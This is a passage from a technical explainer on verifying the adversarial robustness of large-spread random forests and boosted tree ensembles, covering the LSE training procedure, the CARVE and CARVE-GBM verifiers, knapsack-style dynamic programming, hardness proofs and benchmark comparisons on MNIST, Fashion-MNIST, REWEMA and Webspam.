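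For the input with the value 11, all three trees vote as they did before. The attacker can still move this value to anything between 9 and 13, but that range now contains only one threshold, 12.5, so the attacker can change only one tree's vote. Counting the trees whose votes can change is now enough to prove that the forest is robust on this input, whereas the same count was inconclusive for the original forest.

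LSE changes the thresholds but not the shape of each tree or the classes in its leaves, so some inputs now reach different leaves. An input with the value 9 used to go left in the first tree and now goes right, to leaves whose classes the training algorithm chose for inputs above 10. The same happens to values between 12 and 12.5 in the second tree and between 17 and 19 in the third. Mutation can reduce accuracy in this way, which is why Calzavara and colleagues warn against allowing too many passes.

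LSE also changed more than necessary in this example. Lowering only the first threshold, from 10 to 7.5, would have been enough, but LSE always moves both thresholds of a pair and does not search for the smallest repair.

### Hierarchical training

Each additional tree adds thresholds, which makes conflicts harder to avoid. Calzavara and colleagues reduce this problem with hierarchical training. They partition the features into l disjoint groups, train m/l trees on each group with LSE, and merge the results. For instance, a forest of 100 trees can be built from four forests of 25 trees. The merged forest is large-spread because trees from the same group already satisfy the condition and trees from different groups share no features.

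Splitting the forest into groups also reduces LSE's work. In a forest of 101 full trees of depth 6, each tree makes 63 comparisons, so there are about 20 million pairs of comparisons from different trees. With six groups of about 17 trees, LSE has to consider only about 3.2 million of these pairs.

Partitioning the features may make a tree miss patterns that involve features from several groups, because each tree can use only one group. With six groups, a tree trained on Webspam, a spam-detection dataset with 254 features, can use only about 42 of them. In the tuning experiments, leaving the features undivided was best in 18 of the 24 cases. The other six cases all used forests of 101 trees: the three on Webspam, and the one with the largest budget on each of the other three datasets. Partitioning therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the forest is large and the conflicts are hard to resolve.

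### How many trees can share a feature

A feature has room for only a limited number of thresholds, however well a training algorithm resolves conflicts. The limits given in the previous section, 34 trees per feature for a budget of 0.015 and five for a budget of 0.1, follow from the definition of a large-spread ensemble by a short calculation.

Suppose that a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and that r trees compare it with a threshold in that range. Take one threshold from each tree and sort them. There are r − 1 gaps between neighbouring thresholds, each gap is greater than 2k, and all of them have to fit into a range of length 1. Therefore

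(r − 1) · 2k < 1, or r < 1/(2k) + 1.

For k = 0.015, the right-hand side is about 34.3, so at most 34 trees can use the feature. For k = 0.1, it is exactly 6, and r must be strictly smaller, so the limit is 5.

Multiplying this limit by the number of features gives the number of places in the whole forest, where one place lets one tree use one feature. The table divides the places among 101 trees, the number in the largest forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained. It compares their handwritten digit dataset, which has 784 features (one per pixel), with a hypothetical dataset of ten features.

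| Features | Budget k | Trees per feature | Places | Average features per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.015 | 34 | 26,656 | 264 |
| 784 | 0.1 | 5 | 3,920 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 34 | 340 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 0.5 |

With 784 features and a budget of 0.015, the limit hardly matters on average, since a tree of depth 6 makes at most 63 comparisons. With ten features and the same budget, the average tree can use three or four features. If the budget for those ten features were 0.1, at least 51 of the 101 trees could make no useful comparison. A dataset with few features would therefore require a much smaller forest, very simple trees or a smaller budget. The experiments provide little evidence of how well LSE works on such datasets, because Calzavara and colleagues deliberately chose ones with many features, from 254 to 784.

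LSE can technically exceed the limit, because the published procedure doesn't keep thresholds within the feature's range. But if a change pushes a threshold below 0 or above 1, every input in the range takes the same branch, so the comparison stays in the tree without affecting the prediction.

The limit is also optimistic, because it assumes that thresholds are useful anywhere in the range. If the useful ones all lie in an interval of width w, there is room for fewer than w/(2k) + 1 trees. With a budget of 0.0006, a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 has room for 834 trees, but an interval of width 0.01 has room for only nine. A feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 avoids this problem, because every threshold from 0 up to but not including 1 separates the two values equally well. LSE can therefore spread the thresholds across this range without changing any prediction on unperturbed data.

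### How long training takes

Calzavara and colleagues timed LSE on four two-class datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), malware detection (REWEMA) and Webspam. The largest budget was 0.0006 for Webspam and 0.015 for the others. They used one group of settings with which training succeeded in every case: a surplus of six times the final number of trees, up to 500 passes, δ between k and 1.5k, and six groups of features. The table gives the longest time on any of the four datasets.

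| Trees | Maximum depth | Budget | Longest training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 6 | largest | 145 seconds |
| 101 | 5 | largest | 122 seconds |
| 101 | 6 | smallest | 35 seconds |
| 101 | 6 | largest | 1,835 seconds |

The 1,835 seconds, about half an hour, is for Webspam. A forest of the same size with the largest budget took 137 seconds on MNIST, and the slowest forests on Fashion-MNIST and REWEMA took 113 and 13 seconds. Webspam is difficult because some of its important features have values heavily concentrated near zero. An ordinary forest places many thresholds close together there, and LSE needs many passes to separate them.

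In the worst case, LSE's running time is proportional to P·m³n², where P is the maximum number of passes, m is the number of trees and n is the number of nodes per tree. This is because LSE adds at most m trees, or a small multiple of m, and for each one it may have to compare all pairs of nodes in the ensemble P times. Going from 75 to 101 trees should therefore multiply the time by about 2.4, but on Webspam the time grew by a factor of almost 13. The likely explanation is that the smaller forest needed far fewer than P passes, whereas the formula is for a run that uses all of them. Calzavara and colleagues note that their program is not heavily optimised and that better data structures would speed it up.

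These times are for a single run. To find good settings, Calzavara and colleagues tried all 72 combinations of two limits on the number of passes, three surplus sizes, two intervals for δ and one to six groups of features. They chose the combination with the best average of accuracy and robustness on a held-out fifth of the training data. Repeating this search for a large forest would probably take much longer than half an hour.

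### When training fails

LSE fails when it discards so many trees that the surplus runs out. It discards a tree if conflicts remain after the last pass, which is more likely with a large forest, deep trees, a large budget or features whose useful thresholds lie close together. Allowing more passes can help. The best forests of 25 trees all had a limit of 100 passes, while ten of the twelve best forests of 101 trees had a limit of 500. A developer can also divide the features into more groups, train a larger surplus, or accept fewer trees or a smaller budget.

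Settings that let training succeed on one dataset may not work on another. When Calzavara and colleagues retrained large-spread forests to compare them with boosted ensembles, they reused the settings published for each dataset, partly because they knew training would succeed with those settings.

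## Does the large-spread method extend to boosted trees?

CARVE verifies only majority-vote forests, but LightGBM and XGBoost train boosted ensembles, whose trees return scores instead of votes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2025) extends the large-spread method to these models. Under the L∞ norm, verification takes linear time and is simpler than for a forest. Under L1 and L2, it is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, but dynamic programming makes it fast when the distances involved have few digits.

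The large-spread condition constrains only thresholds, so it applies unchanged whether the trees output scores or votes. The smallest attacks on different trees still change different features, and an attacker can still combine them. The hard part is choosing which trees to attack.

### Cheap attacks and valuable attacks

Against a forest, the attacker flips the votes that require the smallest perturbations. In a boosted ensemble, attacking one tree may require a small perturbation but shift the total score only a little, while attacking another may require a larger perturbation but shift the score a lot.

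Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree, called tree A here. The root compares x₁ with 10, its left child compares x₂ with 5, and its right child compares x₂ with 8. The input has x₁ = 9.1 and x₂ = 0.1, and its true class is −1, so the attacker wants a higher score. To keep the numbers simple, features change in steps of 0.1.

| Leaf of tree A | Score | Change needed | Adversarial gain |
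|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | 0.8 | raise x₂ by 5 | 0.6 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | 0.3 | raise x₁ by 1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ > 8 | 0.6 | raise x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 8 | 0.4 |

The adversarial gain of a leaf is how far the score moves towards the wrong class when the attacker pushes the input into that leaf. If the input originally reaches a leaf with score s₀ and the attacker moves it to a leaf with score s, the gain is s − s₀ when the true class is −1 and s₀ − s when it is +1. A negative gain helps the defender, so the attacker would rather keep the input in its original leaf of that tree.

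The last leaf is never worth choosing, because it has a higher cost and a smaller gain than the leaf with score 0.8. The attacker still has to choose between a gain of 0.1 at a cost of 1 and a gain of 0.6 at a cost of 5.

Another tree, B, tests only a third feature, returning 0.05 if x₃ is at most 10 and 0.6 otherwise. The input has x₃ = 6.1, so raising x₃ by 4 gains 0.55. An attacker with an L1 budget of 5 who takes the largest gain first would use the whole budget on tree A for a gain of 0.6. Combining the smaller attack on A with the attack on B also uses the whole budget (1 + 4 = 5) but gains 0.65.

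Choosing the attack with the smallest perturbation first, as CARVE does, finds this combination but fails with a budget of 4. It uses 1 on tree A for a gain of 0.1, leaving too little to attack tree B, which would have gained 0.55 on its own.

### Finding the best attack

Calzavara and colleagues turn the attacker's choice into an optimisation problem. For each tree i and each leaf j that the attacker can reach in it, let Gᵢⱼ be the adversarial gain and δᵢⱼ the smallest change that moves the input into the leaf. A variable zᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker chooses that leaf and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

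maximise Σ zᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

subject to ‖Σ zᵢⱼ δᵢⱼ‖ₚ ≤ k, and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every tree i.

The first constraint keeps the combined change within the budget. The second allows at most one leaf per tree, because an input reaches only one leaf in each. The gains can be added only because the ensemble is large-spread. Otherwise, the change chosen for one tree might move the input to a different leaf in another.

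The largest possible total gain, written Γ, is enough to decide whether the ensemble is robust. Suppose the ensemble gives the original input a total score of s and predicts +1 when the total is at least τ. If the input is correctly classified, the ensemble is robust on it in the following cases:

- The true class is +1 and s − Γ ≥ τ.
- The true class is −1 and s + Γ < τ.

Some ensembles pass the total through another function, for example to turn it into a probability. The method still works if this function is increasing, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores.

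In the example, the original total is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The best L1 attack within a budget of 5 raises the total to 0.90, so the ensemble is robust against this attacker when τ = 1.

Calzavara and colleagues implement this method in CARVE-GBM, a C++ program that reads models trained with LightGBM. The program computes only Γ and doesn't construct the attack. They also describe a slower version that adds up the chosen changes and runs the ensemble on the result, which produces an input that fools the model whenever one exists. Building that input takes additional time proportional to dN, where d is the number of features and N is the number of nodes.

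### Under L∞, take the best leaf in every tree

Any combination of reachable leaves from different trees stays within an L∞ budget, because a combined attack is only as large as its largest part. The attacker no longer has to divide the budget among trees and can take the reachable leaf with the largest gain in each.

For each tree, CARVE-GBM therefore finds the leaves within distance k and adds the largest gain among them to a running total. This takes O(N) time and, unlike in CARVE, the trees don't need to be sorted.

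In the example with a budget of 5, the L∞ attacker gains 0.6 in tree A and 0.55 in tree B, and the largest change to any feature is 5. The total score rises by 1.15, from 0.25 to 1.40, which is above τ = 1. The ensemble is therefore not robust against the L∞ attacker, even though it is robust against the L1 attacker.

For an arbitrary ensemble, the same sum might overestimate the attacker's gain, but for a large-spread ensemble it is exact.

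### Dynamic programming for the other norms

Under L0, L1 and L2, attacks on different trees share the same budget. This makes the problem a variant of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. An item's value is its adversarial gain, and its weight is the amount of the budget the attack uses. Each tree has several items, and the attacker may take at most one of them.

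If all costs are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the problem by filling in a table. The entry M(i, q) is the largest gain an attacker can obtain from the first i trees with a budget of q. With no trees, the gain is zero. For every further tree, the program compares leaving the tree alone with moving the input into each affordable leaf:

M(i, q) = max{ M(i − 1, q), M(i − 1, q − cᵢⱼ) + Gᵢⱼ for every leaf j with cᵢⱼ ≤ q },

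where cᵢⱼ is the cost of reaching leaf j in tree i. For the L1 attacker in the example, the table is as follows.

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Trees A and B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The last entry is the larger of two gains. Tree A alone gives 0.6. Tree B gives 0.55 and leaves a budget of 1, for which the table lists a gain of 0.1 from tree A, so the best total is 0.65.

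The program can add trees one at a time because an attack on a new tree cannot change the leaves the input reaches in the earlier trees. The best attack on the first i trees therefore contains a best attack on the first i − 1 trees for the remaining budget.

The L0 norm of a perturbation is always a whole number because it counts changed features. In the example, an L0 attacker gains 0.6 if allowed to change one feature and 1.15 if allowed to change two. With m trees of depth at most D, filling in the table takes O(m · k · 2ᴰ) time, because each tree has at most 2ᴰ leaves and the program may have to consider every leaf for each budget up to k.

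For L1 and L2, the program adds up the p-th powers of the sizes of the separate attacks and compares the sum with kᵖ. In the example under L2, the sizes 1, 5 and 4 become 1, 25 and 16, and the limit becomes 25. The larger attack on A and the attack on B add up to 41, which is over the limit. The smaller attack on A and the attack on B add up to only 17, so the largest L2 gain is 0.65, the same as under L1.

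Real distances usually have decimals, so the program multiplies the powers by 10ˡ to turn them into whole numbers. Each extra digit makes the table ten times wider. The next table gives the maximum number of steps for an ensemble of 101 trees with 64 leaves each, counting one step for each combination of a leaf and a positive budget. The actual number can be lower because the program skips leaves that the attacker cannot reach.

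| Norm | Budget | Decimals in the distances | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | none | 19,392 |
| L1 | 0.015 | 3 | 96,960 |
| L1 | 0.015 | 6 | about 97 million |
| L2 | 0.015 | 3 | about 1.5 million |
| L2 | 0.015 | 6 | about 1.5 trillion |

The problem is worst for L2 because squaring a number doubles its decimal places. Calzavara and colleagues call the running time pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the numerical value of the budget but can be exponential in the number of digits. They point out that developers often round features to a coarse grid before training anyway, which keeps the number of digits small.

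### Rounding can raise false alarms but misses no attack

If the exact distances have too many digits, CARVE-GBM can round the distance each attack requires down and the attacker's limit up. Any attack within the true limit is then also within the rounded one, so the program never misses it. But the program may also accept a combination that slightly exceeds the true limit, and so report a robust input as vulnerable.

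Suppose an L1 attacker can change the input by at most 1 in total, and two attacks require changes of 0.59 and 0.48. Together they require 1.07, which exceeds the limit. If the program keeps one decimal, the changes become 5 and 4 and the limit becomes 10, so the combination appears to be within the limit. With two decimals, the changes are 59 and 48 and the limit is 100, so the program correctly rejects the combination.

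The rounding error grows with the number of trees under attack. Rounding lowers each cost and raises the budget, each by less than one unit in the last decimal place. If *a* trees are under attack and values are rounded to *l* decimals, the program can accept a combination whose true L1 cost exceeds the budget by nearly (a + 1)/10ˡ. For 20 trees and three decimals, this limit is 0.021, which is more than the budget of 0.015 used in the table above. Rounding this coarsely may cause many false alarms, and the resulting robustness score is only a lower bound on the true one.

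### Why L1 verification remains hard

Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification under L1 is NP-hard even for large-spread boosted ensembles. They prove this by translating the subset sum problem into a verification problem. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target G.

Each number s becomes a tree that makes one comparison, returning 0 if its feature is at most s and s otherwise. No two trees share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget. The ensemble predicts +1 if the total score is at least G. The attacker has an L1 budget of G and starts from an input whose true class is −1 and whose features all equal ζ = 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of trees. All trees return 0 on this input.

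Pushing one feature past its threshold raises the score by s and uses slightly more than s − ζ of the attacker's budget. The offset ζ covers the small extra change needed to get past the threshold. Across all the trees, the offsets reduce the budget used by at most m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. An attack that succeeds within the budget must therefore use numbers whose sum is at least G but less than G + 1. Since the sum is a whole number, it must be exactly G.

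For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the offset is ¼. The table lists the attacker's options, leaving out the small extra changes.

| Numbers whose trees the attacker changes | Total score | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 14 | 13.25 |

With a target of 8, the attacker needs a score of at least 8 at a cost of at most 8. Changing the trees for 3 and 5 achieves this, so an attack exists. With a target of 10, only the last two rows have a high enough score, and both cost more than 10. The ensemble is therefore robust, as expected, because no selection of the three numbers adds up to 10.

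This theorem is consistent with the success of dynamic programming, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are small. For a target of 10, the table needs 11 columns. A 30-digit target fits on one line but needs around 10³⁰ columns. The hard cases for L1 therefore involve distances with many digits. A majority-vote forest avoids them because all its votes have the same value.

### Does the hardness proof work for L2 and L0?

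The theorem is stated for every Lp norm with whole-number p, including L0. Calzavara and colleagues prove it in detail for L1, then sketch how to adapt the proof to the other norms. The sketches for L2 and L0 both appear to contain errors. The L2 result still holds for another reason, but the L0 result seems to be wrong.

For p greater than 1, the published proof replaces each number s with sᵖ, as both a threshold and a score, and the target G with Gᵖ, as both the budget and the score the attacker must reach. For example, under L2, no selection of the numbers 3 and 4 adds up to the target 5, so the ensemble should be robust. The construction sets the thresholds and scores to 9 and 16, and both the budget and the required score to 25. Changing both trees gives a score of 9 + 16 = 25. Starting from features equal to ⅓, this requires an L2 change of only √(8.67² + 15.67²) ≈ 17.9, which is within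 the budget. The attack therefore succeeds, and the construction gives the wrong answer.

Taking roots instead of powers repairs the proof. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already used roots to translate the knapsack problem. An item of weight w becomes a tree whose threshold lies w^(1/p) away from the input, and a weight limit of C becomes a perturbation limit of C^(1/p). Raising the distances to the power p then recovers the original weights. Each tree again has its own feature, so the ensemble is large-spread, although Wang and colleagues were not studying that condition.

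For the numbers 3 and 4 and the target 5, this construction places the thresholds at distances √3 and 2 from the input, with scores of 3 and 4 and a perturbation budget of √5. Changing both trees takes a perturbation of size √7, which exceeds the budget, and neither tree alone gives a score of 5, so the ensemble is robust, as it should be. A complete proof also has to handle ties at the thresholds and round the roots to finitely many digits, but small offsets like ζ leave enough room for both. The hardness result therefore holds for L2 and the other Lp norms with finite p above 1.

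The proof for L0 has a more serious problem. It turns each number s into a chain of s comparisons on s different features, so that the attacker has to change s features to gain a score of s. The numbers 3, 5 and 6 would produce 14 features, but a number with 20 digits would produce at least 10¹⁹. A proof of NP-hardness requires a translation that takes polynomial time in the length of the original problem, and this translation has to write down every comparison in the chain and an input value for every feature. Calzavara and colleagues argue that it is fast because only one leaf in each tree matters, but the path to that leaf contains the whole chain. Their 2024 preprint contains the same argument.

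Their own algorithm also suggests that the L0 problem can be solved in polynomial time. An attacker can change at most all d features, so the table needs at most d + 1 columns, whatever the budget. For each column, the program considers each leaf at most once, so the total time is at most proportional to Nd. Features that no tree uses can be left out, which makes this bound polynomial in the size of the ensemble.

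If this reasoning is correct, L0 verification of large-spread boosted ensembles takes polynomial time, and the theorem's claim about L0 could be true only if P = NP. This is an inference from the published algorithm, not an established correction, so it deserves an independent check. It would not invalidate any of CARVE-GBM's answers, and it would give the program a stronger running-time guarantee than Calzavara and colleagues claim.

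### Limits on the score itself

A developer can also use Γ to check how much an input's score can change, even if its class stays the same. To check whether any permitted change can raise the score by more than c, CARVE-GBM can treat the true class as −1, compute the largest total gain and compare it with c. Treating the true class as +1 gives the largest decrease. In the two-tree example, an L1 attacker with a budget of 5 can raise the total score by up to 0.65 but cannot lower it, because the input already reaches the lowest-scoring leaf in both trees.

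Calzavara and colleagues use this to check three properties that earlier research had proposed for security classifiers, such as spam detectors. Some of these properties concern features that a spammer can change cheaply, and for those the program assigns an infinite cost to changing any other feature.

| Property of an input | What the large-spread condition requires |
|---|---|
| Changing one particular cheap feature by any amount shifts the score by only a limited amount | only one tree may use that feature |
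| Changing any of the cheap features lowers the score by only a limited amount | no two trees may share a cheap feature |
| Changing every feature by up to ε standard deviations shifts the score by only a limited amount | thresholds on a feature in different trees must be more than 2ε of its standard deviations apart |

The original versions of these properties apply to all inputs, but CARVE-GBM checks them only around one input at a time, as it does for robustness.

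The program also handles only two classes. Calzavara and colleagues don't test it on problems with more, and the conference's reviewers listed this as a concern. Devos and colleagues warn about naively reducing such problems to two classes, which makes the concern more pressing.

### Training with barred thresholds

LSE makes a forest large-spread after training by discarding trees and moving thresholds. This suits a random forest because its trees are trained independently. In boosting, each tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Moving a threshold in an early tree would change those errors, so the later trees' corrections would no longer match them.

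Calzavara and colleagues therefore enforce the large-spread condition during training. They modified LightGBM so that it records every threshold it uses for each feature. When it builds a later tree, it ignores any threshold within 2k of one already recorded for the same feature. Later trees can learn to compensate for the restrictions because they train on the errors the restricted trees make.

The order in which the trees' thresholds are chosen affects how many trees can use a feature. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and k = 0.1, so thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart.

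| Tree | Threshold it uses | Range barred for later trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 1 |

The three barred ranges cover the whole feature, so no fourth tree can use it. Five trees could have shared the feature if they had used thresholds 0.05, 0.27, 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. But LightGBM picks the threshold that most helps the current tree, without leaving room for later ones. A single tree can use up the feature, for example with thresholds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For an L0 attacker who can change at least one feature, once a tree uses a feature, no later tree can use it.

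As more thresholds become unavailable, LightGBM has fewer useful ways to split the data and may eventually be unable to build another tree, which ends training early. Calzavara and colleagues report that stopping early did not harm accuracy in their experiments. The trees already built still form a large-spread ensemble that CARVE-GBM can verify, whereas LSE returns no forest when it runs out of candidate trees.

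## What accuracy do large-spread ensembles give up, and what do they gain?

The large-spread condition rules out many of the thresholds that ordinary training would choose, so a model that satisfies it may be less accurate. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues measured this loss by comparing large-spread forests trained with LSE to ordinary scikit-learn random forests of the same size. The loss in accuracy ranged from zero to ten percentage points.

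### Accuracy and robustness of forests

Calzavara and colleagues ran the comparison on the four datasets on which they also timed LSE. REWEMA (malware) and Webspam (spam) already have two classes. The two image datasets have ten each, so they kept only T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST and the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing.

The forests had either 25 trees of depth 4 or 101 trees of depth 6. For each size, the L∞ budgets were 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, except on Webspam, where they were 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0006 because almost no model would have been robust to larger perturbations. This gives 24 pairs of forests. CARVE computed the robustness scores of the large-spread forests, and SILVA computed those of the ordinary forests. SILVA had a limit of one second per instance, so some of its scores are ranges.

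The table shows the larger forests at the largest budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

A prediction counts as robust only if it is correct, so a forest's robustness score can never exceed its accuracy. The difference between the two is the share of instances that the forest classifies correctly but an attacker can cause it to misclassify. On MNIST, using a large-spread forest reduces this share from about 32% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. On Webspam, it reduces the share from 13% to 3%, but the error rate on unperturbed data rises from 6% to 15%, so robustness increases by only one percentage point.

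Smaller large-spread forests lost less accuracy. With 25 trees, the large-spread forest was at most two points less accurate than the ordinary one. All six losses of more than three points occurred with 101 trees. The large-spread forest was at least as robust as the ordinary one in all 24 pairs.

The next table shows how the accuracy of the 101-tree forests depends on the budget.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
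|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| REWEMA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and Webspam falls steadily as the budget grows, as one would expect if the trees have less and less room to place their thresholds. Adding trees can also make a large-spread forest worse. At the largest Webspam budget, the large-spread forest of 25 trees beats the one of 101 trees on both accuracy (0.89 against 0.85) and robustness (0.85 against 0.82). For ordinary forests on Webspam, going from 25 to 101 trees raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94.

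On REWEMA, by contrast, most of the accuracy loss already appears at the smallest budget. The large-spread forest of 101 trees is about as accurate as an ordinary forest of 25 trees, which scores 0.88.

Part of the gain in robustness may come from model selection, because Calzavara and colleagues tuned LSE partly for robustness but describe no such tuning for the ordinary forests. They also report one value per setting rather than an average over several runs, although LSE is randomized.

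### Why REWEMA and Webspam lose the most

To explain the losses, Calzavara and colleagues compared which features the two kinds of forest rely on. They used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across instances and measures how much worse the predictions become.

On REWEMA, the ordinary forests rely heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests use these less and use categorical and ordinal features more. On Webspam, both kinds of forest tend to use numerical features with many distinct values. But the ordinary forests also use some features whose values cluster heavily near zero, whereas the large-spread forests tend to use features with more scattered values.

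Large-spread forests are less accurate because the features they neglect help predict the class. They are more robust because many of those features' values lie close together, so an attacker can easily push them across a threshold. A categorical feature is much harder to attack with a small budget. If it takes only the values 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a change of 0.015 never crosses it.

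The results for other norms fit this explanation. With the same budget, an L∞ attacker is stronger than an L2 attacker, who is stronger than an L1 attacker. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.015, the large-spread forest of 25 trees has robustness scores of 0.83 for L∞, 0.88 for L2 and 0.93 for L1. On REWEMA, with the same budget, the 101-tree forest scores 0.88 for all three norms. Its accuracy is also 0.88, so any loss from these attacks is too small to show at two decimal places.

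The high score on REWEMA therefore depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Changing a field from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, far outside a budget of 0.015, but it may be trivial for a malware author. An L0 attacker would be a better model of a malware author, but the 2023 experiments did not include one.

### Time and memory for forests

For the timing comparison, Calzavara and colleagues chose a case that had been difficult for SILVA, an MNIST ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 with a budget of 0.015. They gave each verifier up to 60 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory per instance.

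| | CARVE, large-spread forest | SILVA, ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 129 seconds | 14,448 seconds |
| Peak memory | 0.03 GB | 64 GB |
| Instances without an answer | 0 | 190 |

The test set has about 4,200 images, so CARVE needed roughly 0.03 seconds for each. It was 112 times faster than SILVA, but this ratio depends heavily on the time limit. If all 190 failed checks ran for the full 60 seconds, they took up 11,400 of SILVA's 14,448 seconds. A shorter limit would have made SILVA look faster but less complete.

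The number of unanswered instances is more informative, because it barely changes once the limit is above a minute.

| Time limit per instance | Instances SILVA could not decide |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 |
| 60 seconds | 190 |
| 120 seconds | 168 |
| 180 seconds | 166 |
| 10 minutes | 166 |

About 4% of the images remained undecided even after ten minutes each. SILVA failed on fewer images with more memory. With ten minutes per image, it failed on 342 with 4 gigabytes, 216 with 32, and 168 with 100. CARVE decided every image in under a second with less than one gigabyte.

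However, CARVE checked the large-spread forest and SILVA checked the ordinary one. This is a fair comparison between training a large-spread forest to use with CARVE and training an ordinary forest to use with a general verifier, but it does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the verifier.

SILVA accepts any forest, so it could also have checked the large-spread one, but Calzavara and colleagues report no such test. It might well have been faster on that forest, because an attacker can reach fewer leaves when the thresholds are far apart. In that case, some of the time saved would come from the forest's shape, and users of any verifier could benefit. Only CARVE, though, is proven to run in polynomial time on such forests.

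### Accuracy and robustness of boosted ensembles

Boosted ensembles lose much less accuracy than forests do. In their 2025 experiments, Calzavara and colleagues used the same two image datasets and Webspam, but not REWEMA, where the forests had lost the most. They tuned the ordinary and the large-spread ensembles separately for accuracy on validation data, with up to 500 trees in each. They verified the large-spread ensembles with CARVE-GBM. They verified the ordinary ones with SILVA under L∞ and the exact mixed-integer program under L0 and L1, with a limit of ten seconds per instance.

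The table shows the largest budget for each norm.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.97 |
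| MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | L∞, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 ± 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.79 |
| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.89 |

Under L∞, accuracy was the same to two decimal places on all three datasets and at every budget. Under L0 and L1, the largest loss was three percentage points, on Webspam, where accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.96. That means roughly four times as many errors, though Calzavara and colleagues call the loss acceptable.

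The small losses under L0 are surprising, because no two trees in a large-spread ensemble can use the same feature. This restriction is equally strict for attackers who can change one, two or three features, and the accuracy is the same in all three cases. On MNIST, the restriction also comes with a large gain in robustness. Changing an important pixel can affect many trees in an ordinary ensemble, but only one in a large-spread ensemble.

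The gain under L∞ is less certain than the table may suggest, because SILVA left so many instances undecided that the ordinary ensemble's score is often known only within a wide range. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.01, that score lies between 0.69 and 0.93, while the large-spread ensemble scores 0.89. The large-spread ensemble is certain to be more robust on MNIST and at the smallest Fashion-MNIST budget. In the other five of the nine L∞ comparisons, including all three on Webspam, the ordinary ensemble may be at least as robust, though the developer still gains an exact score by using the large-spread one.

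No comparison is possible for Webspam under L0 and L1 because the mixed-integer program ran out of time on too many instances. A model that always predicts the more common class is a better baseline there, since no attack can change its predictions and it is right 70% of the time. The large-spread ensemble scores 0.79 against an attacker who can change three features, which is only nine points higher.

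The large-spread ensemble was clearly less robust in two cases, both on Fashion-MNIST. It scored 0.66 against the ordinary ensemble's 0.72 at the largest L1 budget, and 0.85 against 0.86 at the largest L0 budget. According to Calzavara and colleagues, such cases occur when the most accurate large-spread ensemble is noticeably smaller than the most accurate ordinary one. They suggest choosing models by robustness as well as accuracy, which is practical when verification takes seconds. They did not do this themselves because verification was too slow to choose the ordinary ensembles the same way, which would have made the comparison unfair.

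### Time for boosted ensembles

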